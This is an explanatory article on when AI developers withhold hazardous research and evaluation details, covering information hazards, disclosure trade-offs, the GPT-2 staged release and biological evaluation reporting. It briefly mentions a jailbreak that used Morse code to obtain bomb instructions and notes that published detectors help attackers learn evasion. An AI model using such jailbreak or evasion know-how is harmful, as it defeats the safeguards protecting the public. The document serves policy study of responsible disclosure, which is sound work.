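# Withholding AI Research and Evaluation Details Because They Are Hazardous

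## What makes information hazardous, and when does keeping it back reduce harm?

Hazard-based withholding means keeping information back because its holder expects publication to help someone do harm. In artificial intelligence, the holders are mostly the companies that build large models and the researchers who test them. They withhold anything from an entire trained system to one paragraph of a safety report. OpenAI made the practice famous in February 2019, when it announced that it would not yet publish the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. Other fields faced the problem earlier. Biologists have argued over whether to publish certain virus experiments, computer security researchers have long-standing practices for reporting software flaws, and American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it.

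Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe a field with strong norms of open sharing, in which leading conferences increasingly demand code and data along with the paper. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers release their work, Shevlane points out that these scientists build the objects they study, and that the best description of a model is the model itself. Posting a model online lets colleagues check the published results, but it also gives every visitor a working system. Withholding a model is therefore a bit like declining to ship a product, whereas withholding a test result or an attack method means holding back a finding.

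### Information hazards and attention hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information also causes harm, but Bostrom set it aside. Because the definition concerns risk, information can be hazardous before it has harmed anyone, and calling it hazardous does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom expressly declined to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge, and thought that in many cases "the best response is no response".

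Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for specific information that is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared team to work out the rest. When someone demonstrates that something is possible, even without revealing how, others learn that it is worth attempting.

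An attention hazard can arise from information that anyone could already look up. Someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from, most of them poor, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a historical case in which American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own bioterror program. Public worry of that kind reveals to an enemy what its target fears, even though it contains no laboratory method. The common reply that something is "already on the internet" may therefore address a worry about data without addressing the attention hazard.

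Trying to conceal information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is hard to say how often this happens. Nonlinear, which summarized the writing on information hazards for its own projects, relays the point that failed suppressions make the news, while successful ones go unnoticed and so can't be counted.

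### The documents and tests involved

Developers usually publish a system card (also called a model card or model report) with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they built. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for such reporting, notes that these documents often look like scientific papers but give little documentation for tests the company developed privately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a broader document, the risk report, which explains how capabilities, possible routes to harm and protective measures fit together, then assesses the overall level of risk. The company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

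Both kinds of document rely on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the things to test, along with psychological manipulation and the capacity to act autonomously. Evaluators of weapons knowledge mostly want to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools give. A model that recites a page from a standard textbook provides almost no uplift, because people can already get the textbook.

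A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions one system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users wrote the request in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

Redaction and coordinated disclosure are two options between full publication and silence. Redaction means removing passages from the published version of a document while an unredacted version still exists. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that a company might want to redact a detailed test transcript because it can reveal facts about specific pathogens, weak points in the safeguards, or the scaffolding (the software that evaluators wrap around a model to get more out of it). It also suggests tiered reporting, such as showing high-risk reports only to outside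 evaluators with strong security or binding readers with non-disclosure agreements. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from the software industry, means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, contrast it with full disclosure, in which the finder makes everything public at once.

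### What a developer can keep back

A developer can withhold a model, a method, a dataset, a result, or the fact that a result exists. Concealing that a result exists is the most complete form of withholding and the hardest for outsiders to notice. It also follows most directly from Bostrom's remark about demonstrations, because if knowing that something is possible is half the work of achieving it, a report that describes a success but redacts the method still reveals something useful. Methods pose a separate difficulty in AI because good testers and good attackers need some of the same skills. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests that developers could share much capability testing to everyone's benefit, but notes that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive.

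There are usually options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A laboratory might publish a result today, the code in six months, and the trained model only to people who apply for it. Different parts of the work also help different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. The model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) help those who lack the money to train one. Companies worried about amateurs would therefore have reason to keep back different things than companies worried about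 foreign governments.

### Three motives for the same omission

Hazard is only one reason to withhold information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 study of AI transparency and regulation, lists security and trade secrets as separate interests that people weigh against transparency, since openness may reveal vulnerabilities and a company may lose its competitive advantage. Bostrom's catalogue includes both an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains one's know-how, and an "enemy hazard", the risk that information strengthens someone who threatens us. A company may therefore be truthful in calling its training recipe "sensitive" even if it is concerned only about competitors.

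The remaining motive is to keep tests usable. If a test's questions and answers end up in the text used to train a later model, that model can score well without having the ability being tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this contamination inflates apparent capability, and that developers can also game a benchmark by optimizing a model for the score. Hall and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They know of no good counterpart in security research, where publishing a system's details does not normally make it less effective.

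One omission can serve all three purposes. Suppose a company pays virologists to write and answer two hundred questions about what goes wrong when growing a virus in the laboratory. The answers amount to a troubleshooting manual, so publishing them could help someone make a weapon. The material was also expensive to write and would be useful to a competitor. If it were put online, the next generation of models might be trained on it. The company's system card then reports a score without the questions, and readers cannot tell which of these reasons led the company to withhold them.

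It matters whether a company withholds information to keep a test valid, protect a trade secret or prevent harm, because these reasons expire at different times. A test needs secrecy until its owner retires it, and a trade secret is worth keeping until rivals catch up. Information about a pathogen may remain hazardous for as long as the pathogen exists. If a company still withholds a retired test of an obsolete model, preventing harm is the only one of the three reasons left, and it would be fair to ask the company to explain the hazard in detail.

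There is some reason to suspect that companies cite hazards to withhold information for other reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions around publication decisions partly so that laboratories could not use misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". Bostrom, who takes hazards seriously, notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that they reveal less about risks than about capabilities, and noted that good capability results help to sell the product. This pattern fits a commercial motive well, but it also fits concern about hazards, since details about risks are more likely to be dangerous. Even an explicit redaction policy can leave the motive unclear. The introduction to Anthropic's policy gives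 two examples of redacted material, training methods and the organizations the company works with, and neither obviously concerns weapons or attacks.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Anyone who withholds information to prevent harm still has to show that withholding it does so. The most useful framework for this comes from Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether publishing research with harmful uses increases or reduces those harms on balance. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that publication increases harm counts against publishing but doesn't settle the matter.

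On the attackers' side, the first consideration is what they would have found anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover the thing themselves or hear it from one another, and in either case publication adds little. Researchers often add that somebody else will publish the work soon regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason, and would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make. (Otherwise every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the next one.)

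To use a published finding, attackers must also come across the paper, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. A nuclear weapon requires an industrial program, but some software flaws can be exploited with just a laptop. Defensive research can help attackers too, because a description of a detector shows them what to evade. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to make it. This zone is wide when only a handful of scientists in the world could have had the idea, and it extends to novices when someone packages the attack so that they can run it.

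Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from biology. They see little harm in sharing an easily discovered hazard when the plausible enemies are few and sophisticated, since those enemies probably know it already. But publicizing even an easy insight can be risky when there are many unsophisticated enemies, because most of them might never have found it on their own.

Defenders gain from publication if they did not know of the problem, if the news brings more people to work on it, and above all if a solution exists. The solution must also reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws fit all these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates install automatically over the internet.

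In other fields, disclosure helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. For some viruses, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since knowing how to build an enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone design a shelter.

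Shevlane and Dafoe placed AI research nearer the difficult end because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in voices they recognize, which can't be patched like a software flaw and which few people would want to remove. Automatic detection offers limited help. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to spot. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument rests on the structure of the problem and includes no measurements. Its main examples are fake text and fake voices, so it applies to jailbreaks or biological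 test results only to the extent that they share the same features.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations interact. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that attackers do not yet know about. Once attackers know about it, they cause harm H each month until a fix is in place. The fix takes F months, including the time to reach users, and attackers would find the flaw on their own after T months.

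If the researcher publishes at once, attackers can exploit the flaw for the F months until it is fixed. At H harm per month, the total is H × F. If the researcher withholds it, attackers start only at month T, and the harm is H × (F − T), or zero if the fix arrives first. Withholding prevents harm equal to H times the smaller of F and T. With T = 2 and F = 3, it reduces the harm from 3H to H. If no fix ever arrives, withholding only delays the attacks by T months, preventing H × T of harm, though that may still be a large benefit if T is twenty years.

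So far, secrecy can only help because the calculation assumes that the fix arrives equally fast either way. But fewer people work on a problem that fewer people know about, and a vendor may delay the fix without public pressure. Suppose the fix takes 3 months if the flaw is published and 8 if it is withheld, with T still at 2. Publication still causes 3H of harm, but withholding now causes 6H, because attackers find the flaw in month 2 and can use it until month 8.

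| Case | T | F in public | F in private | Harm if published | Harm if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy does not slow the fix | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3H | 1H |
| Secrecy slows the fix | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3H | 6H |
| Secrecy slows the fix, late rediscovery | 10 | 3 | 8 | 3H | 0 |
| No fix, counted over 24 months | 2 | none | none | 24H | 22H |

When a fix is possible, withholding generally reduces harm only if it delays the fix by less time than the head start it gives over attackers. In the second row, secrecy delays the fix by five months but gives a head start of only two. Coordinated disclosure aims for the result in the first row by telling the one party that can write the patch and setting a publication date so that it acts promptly.

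There is evidence that withholding a flaw slows its repair, at least for software in the early 2000s. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure raised the probability of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner. Taken at face value, that means withholding such a flaw made sense only if attackers needed more than about a month to find it on their own.

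Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, challenged the finding that publicity makes vendors patch faster, using a plot of how long the flaws in this data set went unpatched. But the plot does not adjust for how serious each flaw was, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors fix severe flaws faster. If the people who found the flaws tended to report the severe ones privately, both results could be correct.

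A disclosure policy also has to account for how vendors respond to it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets the protected period and a vendor that decides how to patch in light of it, so the time needed for a fix depends partly on the deadline. AI may be changing both how quickly vulnerabilities are found and how quickly they are fixed. Schneier observes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI systems are getting better at both tasks. If others find a flaw sooner, secrecy gives a shorter head start, and it also prevents less harm when patches arrive quickly.

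The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes the same T for every attacker. A state agency may rediscover a flaw within weeks while a lone criminal never would, so withholding can stop the criminal indefinitely without stopping the agency at all. The calculation also ignores an asymmetry that Nonlinear stresses in its summary: a withheld detail can still be published later, but publication can't be undone. This is a reason to wait a little before publishing when T and F are both guesses.

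### Security by obscurity

"Security by obscurity" is a disparaging name in computer security for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall and colleagues trace the opposition to it to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system.

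They grant that hiding the details of a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it, secrecy breeds false confidence, and designers who never face outside criticism repeat their mistakes. Their best example is the anonymization of personal data. Experts had doubted the usual techniques, but organizations kept publishing "anonymized" records, including Netflix viewing histories. Practice changed after researchers demonstrated working attacks on the published data. On this view, withholding an attack does harm because the people who most need convincing never see proof that it works.

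The standard reply is that the argument fits systems that someone can patch. Jeff Kaufman, who came to biosecurity from software engineering, makes this reply in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Kaufman thinks openness has been tremendously good for computer security, where companies can repair their products, programmers can learn from published errors, and users have easy ways to protect themselves. In biology, there is no vendor that publicity could pressure into acting, a specific fix can take years, and a general one may be impossible.

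Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, discusses flaws in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The US cybersecurity agency may publish a software flaw 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Millett doubts that this deadline suits a flaw that could let someone order DNA for making a pathogen, because fixing it may take longer than 45 days or be impossible. He also worries about the unilateralist's curse, the danger that one person acting alone publishes what everyone else would have withheld.

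Withholding information is not always the better choice in biology, however. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize it. According to Lewis and colleagues, few groups could work on a countermeasure because few had access to the toxin or its sequence. When other laboratories did receive samples, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim that antitoxins were ineffective. The secrecy had guarded against a smaller danger than researchers first believed, and it had delayed the correction. Lewis and colleagues judge that at least limited disclosure may have been better in this case.

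Lewis and colleagues are warier about a 2001 paper in which Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a smallpox vaccine alone might not be enough and spurred work on drugs. But the worst case was vaccine-resistant smallpox, and Lewis and colleagues would demand a stronger reason for publishing when the possible harm is that large.

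AI developers can limit the harm from some disclosures but not others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a newly reported jailbreak much as a software vendor would, with a fix that reaches every user at once. Anthropic's plans for its safeguards, published in October 2024, included rapidly retraining its filters against newly discovered patterns. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't reliably update their copies. And if a test transcript explains a missing step in making a pathogen, changing the model won't take that knowledge away from people who have already read it.

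## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, and studies the effects between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way between February and November 2019. The case is unusually well documented because the company explained its decisions at each step and Shevlane later interviewed its staff, its critics and several people who built copies of the model.

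### The announcement

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and found that it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in a matching style. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, in the post *Better language models and their implications*, which also described GPT-2's flaws. The model repeated itself, sometimes described fires burning under water, and wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus.

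OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, along with the dataset and the training code. It released a paper, a model 8 percent of the size, and code for generating text. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive and fake posts, and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It expected others to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the problem.

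Withholding the dataset was not much of a barrier to replicating GPT-2, because OpenAI explained how it had chosen the pages. It followed links that Reddit users had posted and other users had upvoted, which anyone with some patience could also do.

Worry about misuse was only one of OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-2. A senior staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered alarming colleagues by using the model to generate fake news about Theresa May. But Cameron also described the withholding as "a symbolic thing", meant to start changing the field's habits before more dangerous models arrived. OpenAI's staff also felt some urgency to frame the discussion before Google released similar work. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the uses of a related system, and Cameron expected Google to release such work in the usual way.

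### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model, so it developed the procedure partway through. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human effort that took, how soon others would publish something similar, and what misuse it had seen. It judged that many groups could already train a model of the size it was about to release.

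| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector |

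(The announcements in February and May gave slightly lower counts, 117 and 345 million, for the same two models.)

Between releases, OpenAI let selected outsiders study models the public could not download. In August it named four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still recognize the model's output after fine-tuning, which is further training on specialized text. OpenAI wrote a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing the models and published it for other laboratories to use.

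### What the studies found

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from *The New York Times*. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the real ones. A person had generated many samples and picked some to show the readers. OpenAI explained that this imitated how disinformation operations work. The result therefore applies to a person using GPT-2 as a tool, and doesn't show that the model could run a campaign unattended.

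Cornell then asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger models on a scale up to 10. OpenAI's final release post gives average scores of 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. The score rose by 0.65 points from the 355M model to the 774M model but by only 0.19 from there to the full model, and this small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI had already released the 774M model in August, however, so if GPT-2 was dangerous because its text was credible, nearly all of that danger was already public.

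To test deliberate misuse, the Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 models on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, although the researchers thought the results could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that a machine had written it. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not whether any of them wanted to when they could write their own propaganda.

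The staged release might have given researchers time to build tools for detecting GPT-2's text, as a defense against misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, Irene Solaiman and colleagues found that a simple classifier was right 88 percent of the time on text from the smallest model, but only 74 percent on text from the largest. By November OpenAI had fine-tuned another language model to make a better detector, which caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output. OpenAI released this detector to help other researchers, and acknowledged that attackers could use it to practice evading detection.

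A rate of 95 percent is too low for automatic use. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so more than four in five of the flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy between 99.9 and 99.99 percent. The staged release ended after nine months without such a system, and the company concluded that detectors would need to be combined with human judgment and data about who posted a text and how.

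OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources, with state-backed groups at the top. They monitored online forums used by the two lower tiers and saw people discussing misuse, but found nobody carrying it out. In November, OpenAI reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done it. Forum monitoring reveals little about state-backed groups, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

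### The copies

Staged release delays misuse only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model, but other groups began building equivalents of GPT-2 almost immediately. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it.

In late May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, the fake-news model that Shevlane and Dafoe later used as an example. The project had taken about two months. Grover was better suited to propaganda than GPT-2 because its user could specify a headline and a web address, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published the training code but didn't post its largest generator online, instead emailing it to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the team screened these researchers only by searching for their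 names online. The team released the largest version to everyone in September.

On June 6, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 and a plan to publish it on July 1 unless someone offered a convincing argument against it. Leahy, who had never used this type of model before, spent around 200 hours on the work and used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google provided free. OpenAI's secrecy was part of the attraction because it made GPT-2 seem "magical" and "scary" and made copying it cool, so withholding the model had itself created an attention hazard.

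Three OpenAI employees spoke with Leahy, who learned more about disinformation but was still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then persuaded Leahy not to. Shlegeris thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm, but that someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and researchers would then need to be able to delay a release without facing ridicule. Six days after the first post, Leahy announced that the model would stay private.

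Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects Leahy's statements and takes its title from Leahy's announcement. One commenter there called the decision to withhold the copy purely symbolic, which seems right as far as direct harm goes. But Leahy had made the plan when the copy seemed to work, and Zellers told Shevlane that the method was nearly correct and mainly needed more data.

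On August 22, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, two graduate students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and wrote in the title that readers could make one too. It predicted text slightly worse than OpenAI's full model and better than the 774M version. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, which critics cited as proof that ordinary people could not do the same. According to Gokaslan, most of that time was wasted because the pair trained ten models and the first was the best, so someone could have made one for under $10,000 by letting the training run for more than a month.

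Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Programmers must adapt the code for a large model to particular chips, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted people to build such models on its own chips before Nvidia made it easy to build them on its rival chips. Google's staff asked the students to publish quietly. Nvidia released code for training a much larger model but kept the trained model private, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Both companies had reason to make GPT-2-sized models easy to build, regardless of what OpenAI decided.

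In September a team at Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer toward a chosen style, including that of an online conspiracy theory forum. The team had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

### How many months did withholding buy?

OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, from February 14 to November 5. A comparable model was available to anyone from August 22, a little over six months after the announcement. Shevlane estimates the delay at about four to seven months. Seven months fits the Salesforce release. Four months is plausible if an impostor could have persuaded the Grover team to send its largest model in early summer.

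These figures apply to someone who could only download a model. A group with an engineer and a few tens of thousands of dollars could have trained its own within weeks or months of reading the paper, so the staged release would barely have delayed a state propaganda agency. In terms of the earlier calculation, the head start against amateurs was about six months, no adequate fix arrived, and the observed monthly harm was roughly zero.

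The last stage of withholding achieved the least, because from August the public had both the Brown copy and the 774M model, whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's. OpenAI admitted in November that others had released larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Publicity, reproducibility and slower defenses

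Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that they considered the model nothing special and saw no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Zachary Lipton, whom Whittlestone and Ovadya cite, thought withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

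The charge of publicity-seeking is hard to settle because a laboratory that calls its model a new danger is also calling it a new achievement. Shevlane says academic publishing habits make this worse. Progress usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, researchers compete for credit, and university scientists already resent the attention that company laboratories get. By one standard measure, GPT-2 had improved on the previous record by less than a point. Cameron's remarks about symbolism and framing make clear that OpenAI's staff wanted attention. They wanted it at least partly for the question of publication, though, and Cameron said they had expected the reaction to be painful.

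A more ordinary scientific complaint is that other researchers could not check OpenAI's results directly without the model, the data and the training code. The Salesforce team gave reproducibility as one of its reasons for publishing. The damage was limited, since at least five groups rebuilt the model, and Leahy thought the released code was about 80 percent of what someone needed to copy it. But the same evidence counts against the withholding as a security measure, because publishing less would have made reproduction harder and the delay more useful.

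Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models are the best tools for spotting their own text. Zellers agreed, and thought that not releasing such models was the greater danger. OpenAI's research partly supports them, since detectors became more accurate and robust when they trained on text from larger models. But researchers could get that text without the model, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples per model and setting, including output from the versions it was holding back. Outsiders still could not fine-tune the full model as an attacker would and test detectors on the result. Only the chosen partners could do that, which is a good argument for having more partners.

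Defenders of the decision mostly treated it as practice for later cases. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an earlier article there that had asked OpenAI to publish. Zelikman expected a copy to appear within months and conceded that governments and large corporations could build their own, but saw value in working out expectations on a case with limited consequences before a harder one arose. On this view, the short length of the delay doesn't count against the decision.

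### Was the fear right about GPT-2?

GPT-2 was probably not dangerous, or not dangerous enough to justify much sacrifice. OpenAI looked for misuse for nine months and found only discussion of it. The model needed several attempts to write a good passage, so a propagandist would have had to read and select the output, which saves less labor than the phrase "at scale" implies.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. For the first six months the public had only the smaller models, so the lack of observed misuse could mean either that the full model was harmless or that withholding it worked. Only evidence from after August 22 can help show how dangerous the full model was, and OpenAI's last report covers less than three months of that period. Skilled people misusing the model would also have been the hardest to detect.

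Even so, the Cornell scores are evidence against the idea that the full model was uniquely dangerous. If the full model had been dangerous, the 774M version should have caused some visible trouble in the autumn of 2019, and OpenAI saw none.

### Was it right about later models?

OpenAI was always partly worried about GPT-2's successors. Its studies gave some grounds for this, since larger models produced text that was more credible and harder to detect, and the company expected detection to keep getting harder as models grew.

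Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the GPT-2 release five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his view that well-founded forecasts of AI risk eventually come true, but that forecasters have "a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

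That verdict is fair for the kind of harm OpenAI feared, though it does not tell us how much harm machine-written text has done. Withholding only covers a limited period, so a developer who is right about the danger but five years early accepts all the drawbacks of secrecy and prevents almost no harm. By 2024, Willison noted, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20, and much larger models were openly available.

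Clark had also become warier of giving governments power based on confident predictions. In *GPT2 five years on*, Clark opposes several ideas then popular among people worried about AI, including licenses for developers and rules that would make openly available models harder to deploy. Clark kept one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Only this proposal would help with the problem Clark identified, because better measurement would improve estimates of when a danger is close.

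### Was the procedure useful?

Staged release changed what some laboratories published. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, held back its largest copy to match OpenAI. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news but did the same out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter. Facebook researchers kept a 1.4-billion-parameter model private. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur" and credited it with starting a useful conversation whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous.

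Others were more measured. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention and doubted that the fanfare was warranted. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called it a useful experiment that had exposed many subtle difficulties. (OpenAI was a member of the Partnership, so this was not an entirely outside opinion.)

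Shevlane's judgment is "partial success", and the interviews suggest why it was only partial. Companies can review papers before publication and order their staff to wait, and they employ lawyers and policy teams who consider the risks of publishing. Universities have few such controls or staff. In 2020 the papers at one leading conference came from nearly 500 organizations, and any one of them with enough computing power could end the delay for everyone.

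Communication was also poor. The Grover team did not contact OpenAI before its first announcement. The Brown students emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no reply. OpenAI found such conversations awkward because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, and because it often did not know whom to approach. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI helped organize a dinner on publication norms, but the attendees did not reach agreement on whether laboratories should check their papers for malicious uses.

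Staged release also depends on learning something between stages that could change the next decision. OpenAI said in August that misuse of the 774M model or a partner's findings might change its plan for the full model. The Cornell scores did influence the final release, but Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed too. A frightening result in October probably could not have achieved much, because the Brown copy was already online.

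Staging works better when a model is expensive to copy. GPT-2 cost between $10,000 and $50,000 to reproduce, which students with a sponsor could afford. OpenAI kept GPT-3, a much costlier successor, on its own servers and let people use it over the internet, so it could withdraw access from anyone who misused it. A developer that publishes weights in stages can't withdraw them from people who already have them. Developers of later restricted models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could likewise widen access gradually without handing over the model.

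## What do developers leave out of biological and chemical evaluation reports?

A company that publishes a system card still decides what to leave out of it, and this is hardest in the parts about biological and chemical weapons. Ideally, the company would show that it tested the model well by publishing the questions, the model's answers and the experts' corrections, but these are close to the knowledge it wants to keep from attackers.

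Companies mostly test models for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge with benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people try to get dangerous help out of the model and judge how good that help is. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

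In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, proposed rules for who should see which details of biological tests. Its *Issue Brief*, which reflects preliminary thinking across member firms, sorts eighteen kinds of information into three tiers: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. Information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

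Eleven of the eighteen items are public by default. A report should state its research question, the branch of biology, the general design of the tests, and limitations such as low statistical power. For public benchmarks, it should give full methods and results. If people took part, it should describe their training in biology and their experience with the model. It should also name the models, show example tasks, and explain how the evaluators calculated their results. Its summary of the main findings should include the level of risk before and after safeguards. The Forum asks for one sample question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed.

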